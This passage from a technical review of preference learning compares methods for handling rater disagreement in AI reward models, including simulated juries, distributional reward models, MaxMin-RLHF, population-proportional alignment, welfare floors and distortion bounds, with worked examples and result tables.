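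Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, provide a cleaner test because they constructed the population. In one dataset, they assigned each user one of five preference types. Three rare types each made up 5% of users, and two common types made up 25% and 60%. They measured how often reward models correctly predicted which of two answers a user would prefer.

| Method | Accuracy, rare types | Accuracy, common types |
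|---|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley-Terry | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| VPL (infers hidden traits of each user) | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| GPO (learns from examples of a user's choices) | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| P-RLHF (learns a list of numbers for each user) | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| PAFO | 74.5% | 78.7% |

Two of the personalized methods did about as badly on the rare types as the pooled model. All three scored well below the 50% expected from random guessing, so they must often have predicted the common preference for people who held the opposite one.

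If a jury's designer gave these users six of 12 seats and the model predicted their votes with 31% accuracy, on average fewer than two of the six votes would match their actual preferences, and the rest would count against them. With PAFO's accuracy, four or five of the six would match.

PAFO trains a specialized reward model for each type of user, then trains a single model to reproduce each specialist's score differences on that type's comparisons. It needs to know users' types only during training. This narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Real minorities may also be harder to identify than types that researchers assigned.

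In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) had 32 people choose between pairs of answers from Anthropic's public dataset, with "neutral" as a third option. Language models imitated each person using up to eight examples of that person's choices, some with their reasons. The models were less accurate for raters who diverged more from the consensus, with a correlation of −0.46 for judgments of harmlessness and −0.68 for helpfulness.

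On items where a rater disagreed with the majority, the imitation was right only 36–37% of the time. He and colleagues see this as some evidence that the imitations capture individual differences, since a model that always predicted the majority would never be right on these items. But random guessing among three options would be right 33% of the time, so a juror like this would contribute little on the items where dissent matters most. The language models in the study are older than today's best, which may do better.

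Developers can check whether a simulated juror resembles the person it represents. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) describes one test, which predicts a person's held-out choices first with the reward fitted to that person and then with one fitted to a randomly chosen other person. The difference in accuracy is the gain from personalization. If the other person's reward predicts the choices just as well, the juror doesn't capture anything specific to the person it represents.

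### Who fills the seats

Most of the moderators' choices concerned demographic groups, but group labels are only a rough guide to people's views. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), which used the same toxicity data, adding demographic groups to a model that already learned about individual raters did not significantly improve its predictions. This is compatible with Gordon and colleagues' result, in which adding group traits reduced error from 0.90 to 0.81, because they started from a model with no information about the rater. Raj likewise found that of six demographic traits in PRISM, only gender was reliably linked to how people used the scale, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in their offsets.

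A designer who reserves a jury seat for a Black woman gets the predicted vote of one Black woman, who may disagree with most other Black women. Gordon and colleagues draw many juries partly for this reason, and their interface shows where each juror stands within the group.

Redrawing helps less when a group is small. Suppose a group makes up 0.5% of the 17,280 raters, or about 86 people, and the designer gives it two of the 12 seats. Each member then has about 33 times the weight of an average rater. Every draw fills those two seats from the same 86 people, so their quirks, and the model's mistakes about them, don't average out. The interface rejects a group with too few raters to fill its seats, but having enough raters doesn't guarantee that they are typical of the wider group.

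The designer also has a great deal of power. Gordon and colleagues suggest that juries could vary with the topic, for example by reserving six seats for women when a post mentions #MeToo. Whoever writes that rule decides which topics call for a special jury and who counts as affected. The designer can also see the verdicts of different juries before choosing one. Auditors can use counterfactual juries to check how fragile a decision is, but a designer can use the same juries to find which seats to change to reverse it.

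Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use the system to exclude a relevant group, and that a platform could blame the jury for its own decisions. Freedman similarly warns that an appearance of democratic legitimacy could hide unrepresentative outcomes. Coyne's warning about shifting responsibility to raters applies here too, although these jurors never saw the items they supposedly voted on.

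Gordon and colleagues recommend that organizations publish the makeup of their juries and let outsiders try alternatives. They compare this to the right in American courts to object when the other side removes jurors on improper grounds. To judge whether a jury is fair, outsiders would also need to know how accurately the model predicts each group's votes, especially on items where that group disagrees with the others.

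## Distributional preference models: keeping the disagreement

Simulating jurors requires a dataset that records who made each comparison, which many preference datasets don't do. Distributional preference learning works on anonymous comparisons. The reward model gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single score, and the width of the range should show how much raters disagree about that answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed the method alongside their proof that Bradley-Terry fitting ranks answers by their Borda count.

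### A mean and a spread for each answer

One version gives answer $a$ a mean score $\mu_a$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_a$, and assumes that the answer's value varies between raters along a normal curve. A comparison then works like two independent draws, one from each answer's curve, and the higher draw wins. If a rater preferred $a$ to $b$, the loss for that comparison is

$$-\log\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right),$$

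where $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $t$. A wider spread for either answer moves the predicted probability toward 50%.

The categorical version uses a fixed list of evenly spaced values, ten in the experiments. The model learns the probability $p_a(i)$ that answer $a$ has the $i$-th value, and the loss is

$$-\log\Big(\sum_{i>j} p_a(i)\,p_b(j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_a(i)\,p_b(i)\Big).$$

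Unlike a normal curve, these probabilities can describe an answer that half the raters love and the other half hate.

Suppose raters compare four answers to the same question. One is poor and one is excellent. The other two are equally good on average, but one is plain and the other contains a joke that divides raters.

| Answer | Mean | Standard deviation | Beats the poor answer | Beats the excellent answer | 1st percentile |
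|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 2 | 0.5 | 99.8% | – | 0.84 |
| Plain | 1 | 0.5 | 92% | 8% | −0.16 |
| Joking | 1 | 2 | 69% | 31% | −3.65 |
| Poor | 0 | 0.5 | – | 0.2% | −1.16 |

Raters split evenly between the plain and joking answers. But the joking answer loses to the poor one more often than the plain answer does, and it also beats the excellent one more often. The distributional model can reproduce this pattern by giving the joking answer a wider spread. A Bradley-Terry fit gives the two answers the same score if every pair appears equally often, because their win rates add up to the same total.

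The last column shows a risk-averse score, the 1st percentile of each answer's distribution, which for a normal curve is $\mu_a - 2.33\,\sigma_a$. Training an AI system on this score instead of the mean steers it away from divisive answers.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also measure how much hidden context affects a whole dataset:

$$r^2 = \frac{\operatorname{Var}_a[\mu_a]}{\operatorname{Var}_a[\mu_a] + \mathbb{E}_a[\sigma_a^2]}$$

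$r^2$ is the share of all variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers. The rest comes from factors missing from the model's input, such as who the rater is. For the four answers above, $r^2$ is 0.30. If the joking answer's scores had the same spread as the others', it would be 0.67.

### Two goals in one dataset

In one part of Anthropic's public dataset, workers compared answers and chose the more helpful one, and in the other part, they chose the less harmful one. A reward model trained on both parts doesn't receive the worker's goal as input, so the goal is hidden context.

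At first, the raters' goal wasn't hidden well enough for a test, because prompts in the harmlessness part of the data mostly tried to provoke harmful replies and reward models could infer the goal from them. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons according to the opposite goal. They then trained reward models based on a small Llama 2 model and tested them on 187 pairs of answers to prompts designed to trick chatbots. Each pair had one safe answer and one harmful one.

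| Reward model | Training comparisons | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, scored by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, scored by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
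| Categorical, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The ordinary model trained on both goals preferred the harmful answer in a quarter of the pairs. Both distributional models did slightly worse than this when scored by their means, so the improvement came from the risk-averse score, not from learning a distribution alone. A harmful answer that follows the user's instructions is good by one goal and bad by the other, so its scores have a wide spread and a low 1st percentile.

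The harmful answer won in 47 pairs with the ordinary model, 25 with the categorical model, and 38 with the mean-and-spread model. The drop from 47 to 38 is small enough to be chance.

The $r^2$ measure also revealed the mixture, since it was lower on the combined data than on either goal alone. For the mean-and-spread model it was 0.89 on helpfulness, 0.77 on harmlessness and 0.53 on both together, and for the categorical model it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. A developer can use $r^2$ to compare datasets under the same model but can't rely on a fixed threshold, because 0.53 was the value for both goals together in the first model and for harmlessness alone in the second.

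This was a favorable test because the disagreement came from two clearly different goals that applied equally often, while real raters disagree in less orderly ways.

### Contested pairs get confident scores

Zhang and colleagues found that their reward models became more decisive after training on majority-vote labels. They also examined disagreement between real raters, using the individual judgments behind two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They called a pair contested if raters preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were contested, and in HelpSteer2, 24% were.

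The researchers read samples of these pairs to find out why raters disagreed, sometimes noting several causes for one pair. The length or detail of the answers contributed to the disagreement in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and an ambiguous prompt contributed in about a fifth of each. Errors in the answers, which some raters may have missed or thought unimportant, contributed in 14% and 24% respectively. So most of this disagreement looks like a difference in taste or interpretation, although the researchers agreed only moderately on which causes applied.

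Ordinary reward models were about as confident on contested pairs as on agreed ones. On contested MultiPref pairs, they gave the answer they scored higher an average probability of 0.80 after training on majority labels and 0.66 after training on every vote. The earlier figures for pairs where no rater opposed the majority were 0.79 and 0.67. When raters on both sides had strong preferences, the averages rose to 0.82 and 0.69.

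A possible explanation is that contested answers often differ a lot, for example in length. If most raters in the training data preferred longer answers, the model gives the longer answer a much higher score, whether or not raters agree about that pair.

Zhang and colleagues built their own mean-and-spread model, which uses information that the original one discards. MultiPref's raters could call a pair a tie or say whether their preference was slight or strong. The new model sorts the difference between two answers' values, $r_A - r_B$, into these labels:

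- a tie if the difference is between −0.5 and 0.5;
- a slight preference if its size is between 0.5 and 1.5;
- a strong preference if its size is at least 1.5.

Training then matches the predicted mix of labels to the actual mix. Suppose two answers have the same mean value. If the difference between their values has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts 68% ties and almost no strong preferences. With a standard deviation of 2, it predicts 20% ties and 45% strong preferences, divided equally between the two answers. A Bradley-Terry model would predict a 50/50 split in both cases.

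The model also lets the values of similar answers rise and fall together, since a rater who likes one will probably like the other. Zhang and colleagues trained another model to predict the full distribution of the 1-to-5 scores that raters gave each answer in HelpSteer2.

They tested whether each model could pick out contested pairs. The detection score in the table is the chance that a model rates a random contested pair as more divisive than a random agreed pair, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For Bradley-Terry models, they treated a smaller score gap as a sign of disagreement.

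| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, all votes | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Siththaranjan and colleagues' mean and spread | 53.3% | 0.55 | 57.4% | 0.57 |
| Zhang and colleagues' mean and spread | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Five score categories | – | – | 65.9% | 0.65 |

The new models lost little accuracy, but they did not detect disagreement reliably. The best one scored 0.65, which means it still ordered about a third of such pairs wrongly. The original mean-and-spread method predicted individual choices only slightly better than chance on MultiPref, though it had matched the ordinary model on Anthropic's data. MultiPref has only about 10,000 pairs, which may be too few to learn a spread from plain choices.

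AI judges, like ordinary reward models, fail to reflect disagreement among raters. An AI judge that Zhang and colleagues tested on MultiPref declared a winner in 74% of contested pairs and 73% of agreed ones. They also used their five-category model to find the most divisive prompts in WildBench, a public test of chatbots. In 21 of the top 50, the disagreement was over whether the chatbot should answer at all, and WildBench's AI judge always sided with the chatbot that answered. Replacing human raters with a judge like this would decide that question in favor of answering without asking any raters.

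### Reward functions that split like the raters

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* keeps the disagreement in a different form. It trains several reward functions, each with a fixed opinion on every pair, and gives them weights $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_k$ that add up to 1. For any two answers, the functions that prefer $y_1$ should have the same total weight as the share of raters who prefer it. This predicted share is

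$$\hat p(x,y_1,y_2) = \sum_{j=1}^{k}\alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,y_1) > r_j(x,y_2)\big],$$

and the set is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated if the squared difference between $\hat p$ and the true share averages at most $\varepsilon$.

In the five-rater example, two functions reproduce all three vote shares exactly, which no single set of scores could do. One ranks the colors red, green, blue and has a weight of 0.4, and the other ranks them blue, red, green and has a weight of 0.6.

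The number of reward functions needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on the number of raters. Suppose we draw a panel of $k$ raters at random and give each one's reward function a weight of $1/k$. If a share $p$ of the population prefers an answer, the share of the panel that prefers it has an average squared error of $p(1-p)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. At least one panel must do as well as the average, so 25 functions can achieve $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a typical error of 10 percentage points, for a population of any size.

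Finding such a set is harder, because the developer doesn't know any rater's full reward function. The paper proves that unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false, no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated set, even when there is only one prompt and every vote share is known. The researchers therefore add functions one at a time. They train each new function on the error that the previous ones leave, then readjust all the weights.

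They trained sets of up to eight functions on four datasets, one of which used scores from AI models in place of human raters. With two to four functions, the sets already matched the vote shares on new prompts better than any single function that takes one side on every pair. That is a low bar, because such a function treats the majority as unanimous and so has a squared error of at least 0.16 on a 60/40 split. A Bradley-Terry model's predicted probabilities could do better. In the five-rater example, their average squared error is 0.03, compared with 0.11 for the best one-sided function.

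The advantage over Bradley-Terry appears later, when the developer trains a separate AI system on each function and picks one at random for each request, according to the weights. In the five-rater example, strong reinforcement learning on a single score produced "red" 95% of the time. With two systems, users would get "red" about 40% of the time and "blue" about 60%, however strong the training is. The developer could also show users several answers or let them choose a system.

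A calibrated set might contain functions with extreme views, so the researchers prove that removing the worst outliers worsens calibration only to a limited extent. But a function counts as an outlier only if it disagrees with raters at least twice as often as the best possible function does, plus a margin. In MultiPref the average majority is 63%, so even the best function disagrees with raters at least 37% of the time. An outlier would have to disagree more than 74% of the time, so a function could hold quite extreme views and still stay in the set.

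The functions also don't necessarily correspond to real groups of raters, because different populations can produce the same vote shares, as in the earlier example where every pair of colors split evenly. If a developer deployed the wrong calibrated set of functions in that example, half the users would almost never get the answer they like best.

### What anonymous comparisons can't show

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) consider a developer who wants to rank answers by their average reward across all raters. In one of their examples, 90% of raters slightly prefer answer $y_2$, with a reward of 1, to answer $y_1$, with a reward of 0.5. The other 10% find $y_2$ offensive and give it a reward of −10, but also give $y_1$ 0.5. The average reward is higher for $y_1$ (0.5) than for $y_2$ (−0.1). But if each rater chooses according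 to the Bradley-Terry model, $y_2$ wins 56% of the comparisons.

The same 56% could come from a population in which everyone mildly prefers $y_2$ and nobody is offended, so $y_2$ is better on average. If each record shows only which answer won, the two populations produce identical data, so no method can give the right ranking for both.

Siththaranjan and colleagues had already proved a version of this result for raters who always choose the answer they value more. Shirali and colleagues extend it to any model in which the chance of choosing an answer changes continuously with its reward. One of their proofs goes as follows:

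1. Suppose some algorithm finds the correct ranking of $m$ answers more often than chance, using a number of comparisons that depends only on the average rewards.
2. Take any population and shrink it to a fraction $1/\gamma$ of a new one, multiplying each person's rewards by $\gamma$. Fill the rest of the new population with people who are indifferent between all the answers. The average rewards stay the same, so the algorithm must still succeed.
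3. As $\gamma$ grows, nearly every comparison comes from an indifferent person, and the data become indistinguishable from coin tosses.
4. This works for every one of the $m!$ possible rankings. Given pure coin tosses, the algorithm would have to produce each ranking with a probability above $1/m!$. Those probabilities would add up to more than 1, which is impossible.

The proof relies on ever fewer people with ever stronger feelings, but the problem also arises in less extreme cases, such as the example with 10% offended raters. A developer could avoid it by giving up the average as a goal and accepting a rule, such as the Borda count, that ignores how strongly people feel.

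Shirali and colleagues also prove that no standard fitting method can reliably estimate from anonymous comparisons how much reward differences vary across raters. The unsure and divided raters in the Malaysian example, for instance, produce the same data. A mean-and-spread model gets its spread by assuming independent normal curves, and it would treat both groups alike. Distributional models can predict that raters will split on an answer, but they can't show who is on each side or whether stable sides exist.

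Even a little information about raters helps. Suppose the developer records which comparisons came in pairs from the same person, without knowing who that person was. A model trained on these pairs can estimate $J_1$, the chance that a random rater would choose "1957" twice if asked twice, and $J_2$, the chance that they would choose it once and then switch. The variance of raters' choice probabilities is then

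$$J_1 - (J_1+J_2)^2.$$

For the unsure raters this is $0.36 - 0.6^2 = 0$, and for the divided ones it is $0.6 - 0.6^2 = 0.24$.

Shirali and colleagues use this variance to correct DPO, a method that trains an AI system directly on comparisons. Standard DPO assumes that the vote share is $\sigma(\bar d)$, where $\bar d$ is the average reward gap. The correction adds $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma''(\bar d)\,V$ to this share, where $V$ is the variance of the gap across people. They estimate $V$ by dividing the variance above by $\sigma'(\bar d)^2$. In a small simulation, the correction moved the trained system closer to the one that maximizes average reward.

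The correction is an approximation, and it works poorly when a few people feel very strongly. In the example with offended raters, the true vote share for $y_2$ is 56%. Standard DPO's formula predicts 35% from the average gap, and the corrected formula predicts 72%, even when it uses the exact variance.

An exact method needs much more information. Suppose there are a few equally common types of rater, one rater of each type judges every pair, and the developer keeps only the pairs on which all types agree. If each type follows the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that a unanimous vote favors one answer over the other are the product of the types' individual odds. The logarithm of those odds is the sum of the types' reward gaps, and dividing it by the number of types gives the average gap.

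For example, if one type of rater prefers an answer by 9 to 1 and another rejects it by 4 to 1, the unanimous votes favor it by 9 to 4. But the two types agree only 26% of the time, so the developer discards the other 74% of the data. Shirali and colleagues prove that methods like DPO cannot avoid this waste. With more than three types, any loss guaranteed to find the right system must ignore every pair on which the types disagree.

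They tested the method on language models with three simulated types of rater, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The reward model's agreement with the true average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9%, and DPO's rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. To get the labels, they redrew the votes on each pair until all three types agreed, and the comparison doesn't account for the discarded votes. They suggest that training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores may be more practical, but this would again require knowing who the raters are.

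### When a penalty for disagreement becomes a veto

A developer can also act on disagreement after training. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, have an AI system write 16 answers to each prompt and then choose one using

$$V_\beta = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta R}\big],$$

where $R$ is the satisfaction of a randomly chosen rater. (This $\beta$ sets how strongly the rule avoids risk and is unrelated to the one in reinforcement learning.) For small $\beta$, $V_\beta$ is close to the mean minus $\beta/2$ times the variance. In the version that did best, the rule takes all the answers whose $V_\beta$ is close to the highest and picks the one with the least disagreement.

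Nobody has rated these new answers, so as a substitute for disagreement, the method rewords each answer several times and measures how much a reward model's score changes. This adds only about 2% to the time needed to produce an answer. But it measures sensitivity to wording, which may differ from disagreement between people. Zou and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.65 between the two, which fell to 0.41 after they accounted for the answer's length and average score. They recommend the measure for screening prompts, not for estimating how much people disagree.

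On a ten-point scale, people gave DARC's choices an average rating of 8.08, compared with 7.56 for the answers with the highest reward scores. The standard deviation between raters fell from 0.67 to 0.55. On the most contested fifth of prompts, the average rose from 7.62 to 8.34. In another table of human ratings in the same paper, the gains are only 0.13 points overall and 0.35 on contested prompts, so their size is uncertain.

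The rise in the average is surprising, because a rule that gives up some quality for agreement should lower it. Perhaps the highest reward scores were partly due to quirks of the reward model, which is less likely when an answer's score stays high after rewording. If so, some of the benefit is unrelated to disagreement between raters.

Penalizing disagreement also gives more influence to a minority that strongly dislikes an answer. Suppose 90% of raters would give an answer 9 points out of 10 and the other 10% would give it 1. The mean is 8.2, but with $\beta = 1$, the default in DARC, $V_\beta$ is only 3.3, so an answer that everyone rates 4 would be chosen instead. Using the 1st percentile in distributional preference learning can be even stricter. If a categorical model captured raters' values exactly, an answer would get the lowest possible score whenever more than 1% of raters valued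 it at the bottom of the scale.

This gives a small group of objectors something close to a veto. They can block an answer whatever the others think, but they can't get their own favorite chosen if anyone else strongly objects to it. A developer may want exactly that when the request is for instructions on how to hurt someone. On a political question, the rule favors bland answers that nobody minds, and raters who understand it have a reason to exaggerate their objections.

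The mean-and-spread version also can't distinguish strong objections from strong enthusiasm. An answer that a tenth of raters love can have the same mean and standard deviation as one that a tenth of raters hate, and the risk-averse score penalizes both equally. In the college admissions example, if the model recorded customers' differing views of the Pell Grant information as a wide spread, the risk-averse score would push that information even further down, at the expense of the students who need it.

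## Protecting minorities by changing the weights: MaxMin-RLHF and its rivals

A risk-averse score helps minorities only indirectly, by steering the system away from divisive answers. A developer can also help them directly by giving their preferences more weight.

Suppose an AI system could follow one of two policies. Policy A gives 90% of raters a benefit of 1 and the other 10% nothing. Policy B gives the majority 0.8 and the minority 0.7. Averaging selects A, because its mean benefit per rater is 0.90, compared with 0.79 for B. The max-min rule selects the policy whose worst-off group gets the most, which is B, because the minority gets 0.7 instead of nothing.

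Averaging would also pick B if the minority counted for more. With a weight of $w$ on the minority, B wins when

$$0.8(1-w) + 0.7w > 1-w, \qquad \text{that is, when } w > \tfrac{2}{9} \approx 22\%.$$

So protecting the minority here means raising its weight from 10% to more than 22%. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues built a training method on the max-min rule in *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024).

### Why one reward can't suit both groups

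They begin with what they call an impossibility result. Suppose group $u$ supplies a share $\eta_u$ of the comparisons. Pooled fitting averages the groups' choices in proportion to these shares, so the fitted reward differs from the one that would suit group $u$ alone. If rewards are weighted sums of features, with pooled weights $\phi^*$ and group weights $\phi_u$, then

$$\lVert \phi^* - \phi_u \rVert \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}.$$

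$D$ is an upper limit on the size of the features. With two groups, $\epsilon$ measures how differently they choose, from 0 if they choose identically to 1 if one group always picks A and the other always picks B. The guaranteed mismatch is nine times larger for a 10% minority than for the 90% majority. With three or more groups, the bound covers only a group that is the furthest from some reference group.

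A second theorem gives a lower bound on how much reward group $u$ loses from this mismatch when the system is trained on the pooled reward rather than for group $u$ alone. The bound grows as training pushes harder toward high scores.

That comparison is demanding because, whenever groups want different things, any shared system will serve at least one of them worse than a system made for that group alone. Policy B also fails the majority by this standard, since it gives them 0.8 when they could have had 1. The theorem shows that small, distinctive groups can expect to lose under pooling, but it doesn't show that max-min is the right remedy.

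### Finding the groups and training for the worst-off

Chakraborty and colleagues don't need to know in advance which group each rater belongs to. They start with one reward model per group and repeat two steps:

1. Assign each rater to the reward model that makes that rater's recorded choices most probable.
2. Refit each reward model to the comparisons of the raters assigned to it.

The method runs until it converges. It requires a record of which comparisons came from the same person, and someone has to choose the number of groups. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* also makes fixed assumptions about clusters and leaves adaptive clustering to future work.

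Reinforcement learning then solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{u}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r_u(x,y)\right] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}\right),$$

where $r_u$ is the reward model for group $u$. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward under the current system and trains the system toward that group's reward.

This assumes that scores from different reward models are comparable, but Bradley-Terry fitting determines only the differences between a group's scores. Adding 1 to both of the minority's scores would fit its comparisons equally well. The minority would then score A at 1 and B at 1.7. The lowest score from either group would be 1 for A and 0.8 for B, so max-min would switch to A although nobody's preferences had changed.

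A developer therefore needs a common zero point. Wojtowicz and colleagues supply one by measuring each person's benefit relative to a coin toss between the two answers. The scale remains a problem, because a group that chooses more consistently gets larger score gaps even if its members don't care more.

### What the experiments tested

In the first experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write film reviews. 80% of the artificial preferences favored positive reviews and 20% favored short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive but long-winded reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short.

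This conflict was easy to resolve because the majority didn't care about length and the minority didn't care about tone, so a short, positive review pleased everyone. Under policy B, by contrast, the majority has to give something up.

The second experiment used Tulu2-7B, a larger language model, with GPT-4 simulating the raters. The researchers first varied the sizes of two groups and measured how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices.

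| Majority raters per minority rater | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

A minority of one third already did slightly worse than it would have with coin tosses. Making the imbalance five times larger lowered the minority's score by only another seven points and did not help the majority.

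They then trained systems and had GPT-4 compare their answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts, judging by each group's preferences. Across three pairs of groups, the single-reward system trained at ten to one won 45–46% of comparisons judged by the minority's preferences. MaxMin-RLHF won 56–60% of them, and did no worse than the single-reward system by the majority's preferences.

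Part of that advantage may come from the group sizes. The setup described for clustering had 30 raters in each group, so the fairer comparison is with a single reward trained on equal groups, which won 52–54% by the second group's standards. MaxMin-RLHF leads that baseline by two to eight points. With 50 prompts, chance typically moves a win rate by about seven points, so the experiment gives only weak evidence that max-min helps beyond balancing the data.

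### Proportional shares and representative weights

Population-proportional alignment, the method in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, aims to give each answer about as often as it is somebody's favorite. It works on anonymous comparisons, which set an upper limit on how many raters can like an answer best. If 90% of raters prefer A to B, at most 10% can have B as their favorite. The limit for answer $y_i$ is its worst result against any rival, and the system gives each answer in proportion to its limit:

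$$u_i = \min_{j \ne i} P(y_i \succ y_j), \qquad \pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}.$$

In the example, the system follows policy A 90% of the time and B 10%. The minority gets an average benefit of 0.07, much less than under max-min. The method ignores how strongly people feel, so its result doesn't reflect that B is only slightly worse for the majority but much better for the minority.

With the five raters and three colors, the rule gives "blue" 60% of the time, "red" 40% and "green" never, as a random dictatorship would. It does less well in the earlier example where raters split evenly on every pair of colors but green is nobody's favorite. Each color there has a limit of 50% and appears a third of the time. With $M$ possible answers, no method based on pairwise shares can guarantee every group more than $2/M$ of its proportional share.

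Proportionality also reduces popularity. On 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the method gave each group of people who shared a favorite at least 49% of its proportional share. Raters preferred its picks to a random film 60% of the time. RLHF and Nash learning from human feedback, which approximates a maximal lottery, scored 78% and 77% on the same measure, but each gave at least one group's favorite no chance of being picked. A setting in the method lets developers trade proportionality for popularity.

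Another way to choose weights is to match the makeup of the public. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, borrow a procedure for selecting citizens' assemblies. It runs a lottery over panels that meet demographic quotas and makes the smallest chance any rater has of being selected as large as possible. The developer can train on one panel's comparisons, or use everyone's and weight each rater by their chance of selection. Both versions use each rater's average loss, so raters who supply more comparisons don't get more influence.

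Sana and colleagues tested this on PRISM with panels of 145 people matched to US adults on seven traits. They judged the trained systems against 75 principles drawn from a separate representative panel of Americans. Training on one panel ranked first, and weighting all raters also beat ordinary training.

Whether representative weights change the choice between A and B depends on the minority's share of the public. If the minority makes up 10% of raters but 25% of the public, the weights lift it above the 22% threshold and B wins. If it makes up 10% of the public as well, A wins and the minority still gets nothing. The quotas apply only to demographic traits, so they can't correct for a shortage of raters with a taste unrelated to those traits.

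### Welfare floors

Wojtowicz and colleagues propose a more targeted change. The developer sets a minimum benefit, or floor, for each person or group and then maximizes average benefit subject to those floors. If $w_n$ is the original weight of person $n$, they prove that the solution is the same as maximizing a weighted average with weights

$$w_n + \eta_n, \qquad \eta_n \ge 0.$$

The extra weight $\eta_n$ is positive only for people who would otherwise fall below their floor, and zero for everyone else.

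Suppose the developer requires a benefit of at least 0.35 for the minority. Always following A would break this rule, and always following B would give the minority more than it needs. The best solution is to follow each policy half the time. For a mixture to be optimal, A and B must be equally good under the new weights, so the minority's extra weight satisfies

$$0.9 \times 0.2 = (0.1+\eta)\times 0.7, \qquad \eta \approx 0.157.$$

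The minority's weight is now 0.257 out of a total of 1.157, which is again the 22% threshold. Any floor between 0 and 0.7 gives the same weight, and the choice of floor changes only how often the system follows B. The value of $\eta$ is also the rate at which the average benefit falls as the floor rises, so raising the floor by 0.1 lowers the average benefit by about 0.016.

| Rule | How often the system follows B | Majority's benefit | Minority's benefit | Average |
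|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0% | 1 | 0 | 0.900 |
| Population-proportional | 10% | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.889 |
| Floor of 0.35 | 50% | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.845 |
| Max-min | 100% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.790 |

Max-min is the special case that sets the floor as high as possible for everyone at once. A lower floor could guarantee that nobody does worse than under a coin toss, or that nobody loses more than a fixed fraction of the most they could gain.

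If the system only ever had to choose between A and B, it would have to toss a coin to keep the coin-toss promise, because favoring either policy would hurt somebody. Over many queries, people can lose on some and gain on others. For the 2,387 raters from Community Alignment, the floors removed the worst losses but reduced the average benefit, and higher floors reduced it more.

A small number of raters caused most of that loss, because meeting their floors made results much worse for everyone else. The rule also relies on the developer's estimates of what each person wants, so a wrong estimate could give someone too much weight.

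### Distortion: what a rule can cost on average

The table shows what each rule costs in one known case. Distortion measures how bad the loss of average benefit can get when the developer sees only comparisons. For a given population, it is

$$\frac{\text{average benefit of the best policy}}{\text{average benefit of the policy the method chooses}},$$

and a method's distortion is the largest such ratio over all possible populations. In the example, max-min has a ratio of $0.90/0.79 = 1.14$.

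A method that learns from comparisons can go wrong because they only partly show how much people care. If the minority makes up 25% of raters instead of 10%, B now has the higher average, 0.775 against 0.75, although 75% of raters still prefer A. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that each person follows their own Bradley-Terry model. Someone who benefits by $g$ more from one answer than from the other picks it with probability $\sigma(bg)$, where $b$ is how consistently people choose.

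At $b=1$, B wins 50.5% of the comparisons because majority members, who prefer A only weakly, pick B by chance more often than minority members pick A. At $b=5$, people follow their preferences more closely and A wins 56%. More consistent raters therefore show the developer more clearly what they prefer, but reveal less about how strongly they prefer it.

Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person supplies one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

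$$\frac{b}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}}.$$

This is 1.08 at $b=1$, 2.5 at $b=5$ and 5.0 at $b=10$. The proof uses a small minority that benefits greatly from one answer. At $b=5$, let 2.5% of people get a benefit of 1 from one special answer and nothing from the rest. Everyone else gets 0.01 from each ordinary answer and nothing from the special one. Choices between any two answers then split almost exactly evenly, so the special answer can't be identified from the data, even though its average benefit is about two and a half times that of any other.

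Nash learning achieves this bound exactly, so no method has a better worst case. When $b$ is large, RLHF's distortion is at least about $b$, twice that of Nash learning. RLHF's distortion is at most the square of the bound.

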